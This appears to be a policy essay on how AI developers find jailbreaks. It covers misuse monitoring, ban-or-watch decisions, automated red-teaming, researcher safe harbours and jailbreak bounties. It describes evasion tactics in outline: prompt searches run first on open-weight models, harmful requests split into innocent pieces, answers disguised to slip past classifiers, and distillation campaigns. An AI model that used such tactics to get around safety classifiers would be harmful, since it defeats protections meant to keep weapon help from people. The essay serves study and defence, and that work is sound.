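These reports describe few jailbreaks, which is the larger problem for anyone testing selective deterrence. Most of the users asked for ordinary things, such as translations or computer code, and put them to bad use. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation in Latin America. Google (2026) wrote in February that it hadn't seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly, though it had seen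 companies try to copy the models.

The threat reports are therefore good evidence that monitoring uncovers misuse routes, but weaker evidence that it uncovers secret jailbreaks. Developers may be finding many more jailbreaks than they publish, since they have a reason not to publicize any they can't fully fix.

### Should a developer ban a suspect or keep watching?

Once staff suspect an attacker, they can ban the account immediately or leave it open to learn the method. The choice depends on how soon the attacker would come back after a ban. Suppose the misuse does $1,000 of damage a day, the method will keep working for 60 days unless someone studies it, and ten days of watching would be enough to understand and block it.

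| Action | Attacker returns after | Days of misuse | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban immediately | 3 days | 57 | $57,000 |
| Ban immediately | 55 days | 5 | $5,000 |
| Watch for ten days, then block the method | – | 10 | $10,000 |

These figures are invented, but they suggest banning casual misusers quickly and watching professionals for longer. After Anthropic banned everyone it had linked to the virologists' platform, the operator returned within days. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, and Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so it can act against all of them together.

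A developer can learn a lot by detecting a campaign while it is still running. Anthropic caught the Chinese lab MiniMax distilling Claude before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to the model's launch. When Anthropic released a newer version of Claude during the campaign, it saw MiniMax switch to that version within 24 hours. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges in total, though Anthropic doesn't specify how many came after it noticed the campaign.

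Watching suspects can cause harm that the table doesn't show. People lose money while staff watch a scammer, and if the suspect is innocent, staff are reading a stranger's private conversations. Nobody should let an account collect instructions for a weapon just to learn how its owner asks for them.

Developers can avoid the worst of these drawbacks by blocking dangerous answers while leaving the account open. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original requests, so investigating further gave the applicants no extra help. But attackers learn from a block that someone has noticed them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that distillers switched automatically to another access route when a provider blocked them, and checked whether providers had secretly changed the model's behaviour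 to frustrate them.

Secretly changing the answers a suspected attacker gets could mislead good-faith researchers too. If staff mistook a researcher for an attacker, the researcher might spend months studying answers that other users would never get. By contrast, watching a suspect before banning them gives staff time to notice that the suspect is doing research.

### Testing before attackers arrive

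Developers can also look for flaws themselves. Their staff don't risk a ban, know how the safeguards work and can test a model before release. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more vulnerable to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings, and that in some tests they had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026).

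Anthropic found this with newly developed tests, when customers were already using Opus 4.5. The company deserves credit for looking and for publishing the result. But Opus 4.5 had the weakness before anyone wrote a test for it, and an attacker could have found it first.

Invited experts and public institutes can think of tests that the developer's staff haven't considered. Institutes also don't sell the model, so they have less reason to play down a flaw. Even their testing has limits. Tests before Fable 5's launch found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower one.

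Outsiders can also check the developer's reasoning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support that part's conclusion. One problem was a survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. That part of the report concerned AI doing research, not misuse, so the review isn't direct evidence about jailbreaks. But staff who judge their own company's safeguards could also draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't adequately support.

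### Does automation help defenders more than attackers?

Automated testing can try far more attacks than people can. A program, often another language model, writes attack prompts, sends them to the model being tested, scores the answers and builds on the prompts that come closest to working. This method is well suited to finding rewordings of known jailbreaks.

Attackers can automate the same work. The laboratory that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude was already searching on a large scale. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A similar loop could rewrite prompts until a safeguard failed. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting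 to groups of AI agents that work autonomously.

Automated search should still favour the developer on a hosted model. An attacker can often test malware privately, but has to send every trial prompt to the company that runs the model. If the developer recognised 2% of attempts, a search of 12,000 attempts would produce about 240 flags. The developer can run the same search without risking detection, and can fix what it finds before launch.

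Attackers can get around this by searching on an open-weight model, then trying only the best prompts on the hosted one. Many will fail, but ten attempts leave much less evidence than 12,000. Automation therefore helps attackers most when open and hosted models share flaws.

Outside researchers are probably becoming less necessary for finding routine variations on known attacks, which a developer's own software can easily produce. They are harder to replace for finding new types of flaw. Someone has to decide what counts as success in an automated search, and a scoring program that can't distinguish working instructions for a weapon from unworkable ones may give nonsense a high score or miss a real danger. If the scoring program is built on the same model as the safeguard, it may also make the same mistakes.

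In-house testers may also concentrate on the wrong models. A developer has the most reason to test its newest model before a launch, while attackers often choose an older one with weaker safeguards. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models.

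## Would protecting researchers from bans and lawsuits help defenders find flaws first?

If developers still need outsiders to find new types of flaw, and punishment keeps some of them away, an obvious remedy is a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish them. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts.

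In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise researchers protection from bans and lawsuits. They wanted the promises to cover research on any output that a usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks unrelated to traditional security.

### The two promises

Under the legal promise, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and not sue researchers for breaking technical locks. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would state that the work was in good faith.

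In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the developer lists
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- leave other people's data alone, and stop, report and delete it if they come across any

Under the protections Longpre and colleagues propose, nobody would need approval first. If a dispute arose, researchers would have to show that they had kept to the rules, whatever their job or qualifications. A reseller who found a jailbreak and sold it couldn't show this, so the developer could still sue. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the developer shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

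Judging people afterwards works less well for suspensions, because the developer has to decide what to do about an account while suspicious prompts are still arriving. One solution is for universities, nonprofits or public bodies to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own keys to the model, so the developer could trace any misuse to that organisation and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan has done a similar job for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

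The other solution is an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Researchers would register their projects beforehand on a form naming their institution, the account, the forbidden topics they plan to test and the dates. If automatic checks later flagged the account, staff would look for a matching form, then check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts fit the plan and whether the researcher has published any flaw too early. If there were no form, the developer could suspend the account as usual.

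### Would an appeal be enough?

In the earlier invented example, a researcher faced a 20% chance of a $50,000 loss and stopped testing, because the expected loss of $10,000 was greater than the $5,000 benefit. Suppose nine in ten banned researchers get their accounts back on appeal, after losing $2,000 of work while they wait. The average cost of a ban falls to $6,800 and the expected loss to $1,360. That is less than the benefit, so the researcher keeps testing, even though the developer bans as many people as before.

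With these figures, appeals have to succeed for just over half of banned researchers, and researchers have to expect them to. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about one ban for every nine or ten appeals. Researchers may do much better than that, because the figure includes appeals from fraudsters and people in unsupported countries. But someone deciding whether to start a project can't know whether they do.

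How quickly decisions are made also matters. If waiting for a decision cost the researcher $30,000 in lost work, the expected loss would be at least $6,000, and they would stop even if they were certain to win. Longpre and colleagues give a 30-day limit as an example, but a wait that is fine for a professor with other projects might be ruinous for a student with a deadline.

A legal safe harbour would do less in this example. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500,000 lawsuit would add $500 to the researcher's expected loss of $10,000, so removing that risk wouldn't change the decision. Real researchers may fear lawsuits more than this sum implies, especially if they have no university lawyers to defend them.

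### How serious is the legal threat in the United States?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the authorisation they have. Since usage policies forbid jailbreaking, a developer could argue that a jailbreaker has exceeded their authorisation. That argument has been weaker since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people don't break the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The case concerned a policeman who took money to search a licence-plate database. The court left open how far a contract can define what someone is entitled to access.

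The same Act makes some unauthorised access a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It may also leave out some AI research, because a model that writes racist abuse doesn't obviously have a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

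The other law that worries researchers is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, and according to the Federal Register (2024), nobody opposed its renewal that year. In the same round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in AI models. HackerOne, academics and others asked the Office to broaden his proposal to cover research into other harmful outputs.

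In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the requested exemption because the research described probably doesn't violate section 1201. A jailbreak prompt goes through the model's safeguards like any other prompt, and those safeguards let countless prompts through without requiring a password or anything like one. Opening a new account after a ban doesn't bypass an access control either, because the new login details are valid, though hacking into an account would.

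The Office also found no specific example of research that someone had dropped because of section 1201. It concluded that terms of service and bans were the real obstacle, and that a copyright exemption couldn't remove them. It also worried that an exemption would imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, even though the Office refused the exemption.

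The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would count as breaking a digital lock, and it supported an exemption. A court could side with either agency.

Section 1201 therefore looks like a weaker threat to people who test models with prompts than Longpre and colleagues feared. That strengthens the case for their technical safe harbour, because developers can still ban researchers even if the legal risk is smaller. A developer that never intends to sue researchers could also help by saying so clearly, and would give up very little.

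The next round of section 1201 exemptions has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence, and any exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office intends to recommend renewing the exemption for security research. Anyone asking for an AI exemption would need to point to a real project that somebody abandoned because of section 1201, which the 2024 petitioners did not do.

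None of this changes the criminal law on child abuse imagery, which no developer can waive for a researcher.

### HackerOne's version

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that organisations on its platform can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims.

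HackerOne's guide for customers specifically mentions attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, so it covers jailbreaks. Under the guide, an organisation shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. Both rules are close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted.

However, the promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. A shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model can't make promises for that company, which may still ban the researcher. Adopting the safe harbour also doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test.

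Neither the announcement nor the guide mentions account suspensions. The exceptions to the terms of service might prevent some bans, but an automatic check that flags a jailbreak can't detect whether HackerOne's protection covers the user. Unless the developer's enforcement staff have a list of protected accounts, a researcher could follow all the rules and still lose access.

When HackerOne launched the safe harbour, it didn't name any adopters. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had adopted it. Programmes that adopt the safe harbour display a badge, so researchers can check for it before they start.

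HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research, introduced in 2022, gives a rough idea of how quickly such promises spread. The company describes it as widely adopted. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 programmes (29%) visible to one researcher's account in May 2026, though pwnkit doesn't publish the data behind that count. The AI safe harbour will probably spread more slowly, because programme owners have to choose it, whereas new programmes now get the older one automatically.

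### What developers promise in their own terms

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to sue people who report flaws in good faith, but the promise covers traditional security flaws and excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic also keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. It welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email under the same policy, but doesn't protect the testing that found them. Anthropic's HackerOne programme, which accepts cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, fills part of this gap.

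OpenAI's written promise went further. The version it adopted in January 2024 covered "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was unclear. They emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research and got no reply.

In 2024, Cohere took the simpler approach of allowing people to attack its models, as long as they immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the result. This changed the rule itself, so researchers who met those conditions wouldn't be breaking it. X has since expressly forbidden jailbreaks.

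The EU has secured a stronger commitment than most of these through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards where those exist. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions much like the duties that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

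This promise is both a legal and a technical safe harbour, but it seems to protect only the evaluators that developers choose, using criteria they have to publish. Someone who finds a jailbreak without having applied still risks a ban or a lawsuit.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime whatever the motive. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws.

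| Scheme | Rules out a lawsuit by the developer? | Rules out suspension? | Covers jailbreak testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Mostly, through advance approval or appeals | Yes |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Yes, if Anthropic accepts that the work was in good faith | Not mentioned | No |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, on listed systems |
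| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, for chosen evaluators |

### Why vetted access is different

Vetted access programmes mainly help specialists find flaws in other software, though developers might cite them as proof that they already support serious researchers. A safe harbour lets someone attack the model's own safeguards without losing their account, and the developer can keep those safeguards fully switched on.

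An approved specialist may even be worse placed to test those safeguards. If Anthropic relaxes its biology classifiers for a trusted virologist, the virologist no longer faces the obstacles an attacker would have to get past. Relaxed access does help testers judge how serious a jailbreak is, because they can compare the jailbroken answer with what the model would write without safeguards and tell whether it is dangerous or a weak imitation.

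Programmes that invite people to attack a model are often small and run by the developer. CyberScoop describes OpenAI's network of outside testers, who apply to join and then wait for OpenAI to commission work. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. A tester with ten hours can try the developer's ideas but will struggle to spend a month investigating a strange result of their own.

Trusted access to the most powerful models is also limited. Anthropic's list for Mythos had only about 160 organisations before the dispute in June. A group of that size would exclude most universities and nearly all independent researchers. There may be good reasons to keep it small, given what Mythos can do, but developers can't then present it as a substitute for wider testing.

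Some researchers are also excluded because of where they live. Anthropic's disclosure policy bars anyone living in a country under US sanctions, and a researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve breaks the rules just by opening an account. Some of these researchers speak languages in which few people test the models.

### Could attackers pose as researchers?

Every attacker has a reason to claim to be a researcher, and some would be convincing. The people in Anthropic's biology cases seem to have been real scientists, but Anthropic still couldn't tell what they intended. Even if a university confirms that someone works in its virology department, it can't know what that person will do with a model's answers.

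The legal promise gives very little to an attacker posing as a researcher. To rely on it, they would have to show that they reported the flaw promptly and harmed nobody, and doing both would help defenders.

The promise not to ban researchers is riskier, because an impostor could keep testing on an account that would otherwise have been closed. But professionals can already buy another account for about $20, which makes bans a poor deterrent for them and limits what a safe harbour could offer them. Joining a scheme that asks for a name, an institution and a list of forbidden topics would also make them easier to catch.

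Casual misusers are a bigger concern, since bans do deter them. If anyone could escape a ban by claiming to be only testing, many would make that claim. Requiring registration in advance prevents this, because registering after getting caught doesn't count. But it also denies protection to honest users who find a jailbreak by accident while doing something else.

Criminals could also steal a researcher's key. Much of the trade in model access already relies on stolen keys, and one that rarely triggers a ban would sell for more. Developers can limit the damage by still blocking dangerous answers on protected accounts and by watching for prompts that don't match the registered plan. If an account registered for a study of insults is used to ask about nerve agents, the developer should at least call the researcher.

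Participants in the 2023 DEF CON testing event weren't banned for inappropriate prompts, so the event is a precedent for lifting bans safely. But it lasted only a few days, and participants used laptops that the organisers controlled. Finding a new type of flaw is likely to need a year-long study from someone's office, which is harder to supervise.

Registering researchers might make attackers easier to detect. Developers currently have to distinguish attackers from researchers whose prompts look the same. If most researchers registered, a long run of jailbreak attempts from an unregistered account would be more suspicious than it is today.

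### Who would get through the vetting?

Longpre and colleagues complain that access to developers' programmes depends on knowing the right people, and they propose asking universities to vet applicants. This would probably help academics a great deal, but it would do less for everyone else, as the example they use most shows.

Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney kept closing, is one of the paper's authors and the only one listed without an institution. In the sketched appeals process, staff would first check whether the account belongs to a recognised institution, and Southen's would fail that check. The paper suggests adding nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which studies language models, and an independent researcher could perhaps register through one. But the nonprofit would be responsible for whatever that person did with its key, so it would have good reason to be selective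 about whom it registers.

Developers could also sign up a few friendly universities and leave out their critics. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that developers choose partners with help from the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing power and models with researchers.

An appeal based only on conduct would be fairer to independent researchers. Staff would consider what the person tested, whether they reported what they found and whether anyone was harmed, but not where they work. This would be slower and more expensive than relying on a university to vouch for people, because staff would have to review each case themselves. A developer could reasonably use both, quickly approving people whom an institution supports and offering everyone else a conduct-based appeal.

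### Would much change if enforcement is already lax?

A promise not to ban researchers does little where developers rarely ban them. In the invented example, a researcher who faces a 5% chance of a ban tests the model anyway. The U.S. Copyright Office found many published attacks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and no sign that the companies had obstructed this research. Southen also finished the Midjourney project after opening two more accounts.

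But the effect of a safe harbour depends on which developer offers it. The Copyright Office also describes *Masterkey*, a jailbreak study that left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main tests, partly because Ernie was built for Chinese and partly because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended. A safe harbour at Baidu might have changed that study, but one at OpenAI would not have.

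Even a small risk can also affect which model a researcher chooses. The researcher with a $4,000 project available on an open-weight model left the closed model once the chance of a ban passed 2%. A credible promise of protection would matter to that researcher even under enforcement that most people would call lax, and it would bring work back to the hosted models whose classifiers can't be tested anywhere else.

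### What would it do to the race?

The earlier model of the race between attackers and defenders gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose outsiders would do a fifth of the defenders' searching if nothing deterred them, and enforcement deters half of them. If a safe harbour brought them all back, the defenders' discovery rate would rise from 0.45 to 0.5 a year. With the attackers' rate at 0.25, the share of flaws that attackers find first would fall from 36% to 33%, and the average attacker-only window would shrink from nine and a half months to eight.

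That modest gain would be easy to lose. If the scheme also helped attackers search 11% faster, they would find flaws first as often as before.

The result is very different for flaws that staff neglect. Suppose outsiders do four-fifths of the searching for some type of flaw, and enforcement again deters half of them. Protecting outsiders would raise the defenders' rate from 0.3 to 0.5, cut the attackers' share from 45% to 33%, and shorten the average window from 18 months to eight. Attackers would have to become about two-thirds faster to regain their old share.

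A developer that doesn't want to protect everybody should therefore start with the subjects and languages that its own staff test least. Developers often do the reverse, because the topics they police most heavily, such as biological weapons, are also where they have concentrated their own experts. Outsiders add less on those topics, and admitting an impostor could do the most harm.

### Has this worked for ordinary software?

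Software researchers have had some legal protection for years. When their section 1201 exemption came up for renewal in 2024, petitioners told the Copyright Office that professors relied on it to study voting machines, smartphones and devices used in finance. This is good evidence that researchers value the exemption, but it doesn't show how much of the work would have happened without it.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy is no easier to assess. Park and Thomas held their interviews after it took effect and still heard from people who feared the law. But the interviewees described events spanning more than three decades, so their accounts can't show whether the policy reduced that fear. They worried about contracts more often than about anti-hacking laws, and a policy on criminal charges doesn't address contracts.

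Advocates of safe harbours for AI research haven't produced before-and-after evidence. In its announcement, HackerOne claims that its framework enables faster research but gives no figures. Longpre and colleagues argue that a well-designed safe harbour would do more good than harm, but admit that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

HackerOne is well placed to do that study. It could compare the reports that programmes received before and after adopting the AI safe harbour with those of similar programmes that never adopted it. It should count only flaws that the developer didn't already know about, since many reworded jailbreaks would otherwise look like success. Developers could also search their stored conversations for each newly reported jailbreak to see whether anyone had used it before the report. The main difficulty is that the first organisations to adopt a safe harbour will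 probably be those that already treated researchers well, so their researchers had the least to fear.

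## Do bounties bring in flaws that attackers would otherwise hold alone?

A safe harbour only removes a punishment, but a bounty also offers a reward. A developer that wants to buy jailbreaks has to let people look for them, so a bounty authorises tests that the usage policy would otherwise forbid. It also gives anyone who already has a jailbreak a legal buyer.

For the researcher in the earlier invented example, a bounty's permission to test is worth more than its prize money. That researcher stopped testing because the expected loss from a ban was $10,000 and the benefit was only $5,000. Suppose a bounty pays $50,000 and the researcher has a 2% chance of winning it. The prize adds $1,000 to the expected benefit, while the permission removes the whole $10,000 loss. Without the permission, the researcher would need a better than 10% chance of winning to resume testing.

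### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic published *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* in the summer of 2024 and then began paying specifically for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of the company's new classifiers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that nobody found one, despite a $15,000 reward.

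A public challenge in 2025 went differently. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned a total of $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several jailbreaks.

The participants averaged nearly 900 interactions each. Sending that many jailbreak attempts from an ordinary account would be a serious risk, so the challenge probably brought in work that many people wouldn't otherwise have done. The larger group succeeded where a smaller one had failed, but the two attacked different versions of the classifiers, so group size may not explain the difference.

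Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic gave invited testers access to a version of its defenses that it hadn't yet released. Testing before release is the clearest way for a bounty to let defenders find flaws first, because attackers can't use a jailbreak on a system they can't reach. They may still know the technique from an older model.

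### What Anthropic fixed

The first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attacks split harmful information into innocent-looking pieces, and others disguised the model's answer so that a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it.

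Anthropic responded by replacing its separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This classifier more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added a first check that uses little computing power and sends only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifiers. The final system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model, compared with nearly 24% for the original.

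Testers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the original weaknesses bounty hunters found, so this improvement may be partly due to its own staff. Most attempts are probably variations on familiar ideas, and a new idea could work almost every time, so an attacker's chance of success isn't one in 198,000.

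### What OpenAI and Google pay for

OpenAI originally excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". By July 2025 OpenAI had made an exception for biology and chemistry, and its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions.

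The terms have become more generous since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for answers to only five questions, all on biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for the increase and didn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier prize.

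OpenAI's public safety bounty, which mostly concerns AI agents, pays up to $7,500, according to the technology reporter Tom Quinn. OpenAI can pay far more for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company raised those payments in November.

| Programme | What it pays for | Largest payment | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
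| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | By application |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and similar risks | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI security bounty | Ordinary security flaws | $172,000 | Public |
| Google AI bounty | Attacks on users' accounts and data, among others | $20,000 | Public |
| Anthropic classifier bounty, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | By invitation |

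A skilled bounty hunter who followed the largest payments would look for ordinary security flaws instead of jailbreaks. Maximum rewards can overstate what hunters usually earn, though, because OpenAI reserves its largest security payments for exceptional findings. Most critical flaws in its core products earn no more than $30,000 before bonuses.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty because it doesn't consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek. It does pay for other AI flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts Google's total payments for AI flaws at $890,000. Even if Google paid all of that in 2025, it would be only about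 5% of what it spent on bounties that year.

### Can a bounty outbid criminal buyers?

OpenAI's $50,000 bounty pays once, while a seller can sell the same jailbreak instructions many times. At $30 a set, the typical price Group-IB reported, a seller would need about 1,670 customers to match the bounty. Few seem to have that many, since Group-IB estimated that at least three sellers of unrestricted chatbots had just over 1,000 customers between them.

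Suppose a seller expects 200 sales of a jailbreak, worth $6,000 in total. If the jailbreak qualified for the $50,000 reward, the seller, judging by money alone, should prefer to report it even with a one-in-eight chance of getting paid.

Most jailbreaks on sale probably wouldn't qualify. Forum users mainly want help with hacking, fraud and sexual material, while OpenAI's largest jailbreak reward is for biology. The $30 is only an asking price, often for something that doesn't work, whereas OpenAI pays for results it has checked. Its GPT-5.5 terms reserved the full reward for the first person to find a qualifying jailbreak.

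A successful jailbreak may be worth less to a criminal than to a developer because it can make the model less capable. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaking methods reduced a model's score on a graduate-level science exam from 74% to as little as 32%. A developer might still pay for such a jailbreak because it reveals a gap in the safeguards, but someone who needs working code would be better off with a weaker model that never refuses.

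Some sellers could take both payments by selling a jailbreak for a few weeks, then reporting it when their customers' requests are about to expose it. The rule that only the first finder gets the full reward discourages this, because another hunter might report the jailbreak in the meantime. A developer could also check its records and refuse to pay if other people had already been using the method.

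Bounties can make jailbreaks more expensive for criminals even when nobody claims the reward. In May 2025, a member of the Exploit forum said that developers would pay $15,000 to $20,000 for a Claude jailbreak, which was roughly right, since Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 that month. Someone who knows this has little reason to accept $500 from another criminal. But neither price is likely to tempt a spy who wants to use the jailbreak, and an anonymous seller may not want to give their name and affiliation on OpenAI's application form.

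### Why bounty hunters move on

Bounty hunters tend to find the easy flaws first. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls too quickly for larger rewards to make up for it. Hunters therefore have reason to switch to new programmes, where easy flaws remain.

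OpenAI's new security bounty should counteract some of this. Pogorelec describes larger bonuses for loyal hunters and short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features. The bonuses give hunters a reason to stay, and the campaigns direct them to code that nobody has examined yet.

AI developers have an advantage here, because each new model brings new safeguards to test. Moving the bounty to the newest model keeps hunters interested, but it can leave no bounty for flaws in the previous one, which attackers can keep targeting. OpenAI stopped accepting GPT-5.5 jailbreaks in its biology programme after 27 July 2026. A jailbreak found in August could earn the reward only if it also worked on GPT-5.6.

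Hunters also risk doing the work and getting nothing because someone else reported the flaw first. Google (2023) excluded issues it already knew about from its rewards, which is a common rule. Suppose a month's work gives a hunter a 20% chance of finding a $25,000 jailbreak. That is worth $5,000 on average, but only $2,500 if half of such discoveries are duplicates. Only the developer knows which reports are duplicates, so hunters have to trust its decision. Earlier research that Piao and colleagues cite found that hunters were already frustrated by slow replies and arguments over how serious a flaw was.

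Developers should keep duplicate reports. If three people independently report the same jailbreak within a month, an attacker could probably find it too, so the developer should fix it before a jailbreak that only one person has reported.

### Could a bounty encourage an earlier launch?

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang, 2024) uses game theory to model how bounties affect software vendors. In the model, higher bounties make ethical hackers work harder, so they are more likely to find severe flaws before malicious hackers do. Vendors with bounties make more money on average, and they release their software earlier, with more flaws in it.

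An earlier release could cancel some of the benefit. Suppose a bounty raises the rate at which defenders find each flaw from 0.5 to 0.6 a year, while the attackers' rate stays at 0.25. Attackers are then first to find 29% of the flaws instead of 33%. But if the developer also releases the model earlier, with 120 flaws instead of 100, attackers are first to find 35 flaws instead of 33. The bounty might still be worthwhile, because defenders catch up after an average of 20 months instead of 24.

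AI developers may not behave this way. Competition and the cost of computing power probably affect a launch date more than a $50,000 reward does. The model is more useful as a warning against relying on a bounty instead of testing before release, when attackers have no access.

### Who gets invited?

Private bounties can exclude the same people that bans deter. Applicants to OpenAI's biology programme have to describe their experience and must already have a ChatGPT account, so someone who lost their account for jailbreaking may be unable to apply. In 2025 Anthropic looked for experienced testers or people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. Researchers who obeyed the usage policy could have gained that experience only on open-weight models or in an authorised programme.

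Both companies also let earlier applicants or participants move on to later programmes. This saves time and keeps good testers involved, but it does little to bring in anyone new.

Developers have practical reasons to limit who can take part. Anthropic said that inviting testers let it give them timely feedback. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how the software platform split its bounty into public and private schemes. A developer that offered everyone $50,000 for a jailbreak would surely get a similar flood of reports. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor profits most by inviting fewer ethical hackers than the number of attackers it expects, though the most profitable number may not be the safest.

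A public first round would be fairer than judging people by their affiliation. Anyone could attempt a few standard questions, as they could in Anthropic's 2025 challenge. The developer could then invite those who did well to the next round, including unknown students with a good jailbreak.

### What happens to a secret jailbreak?

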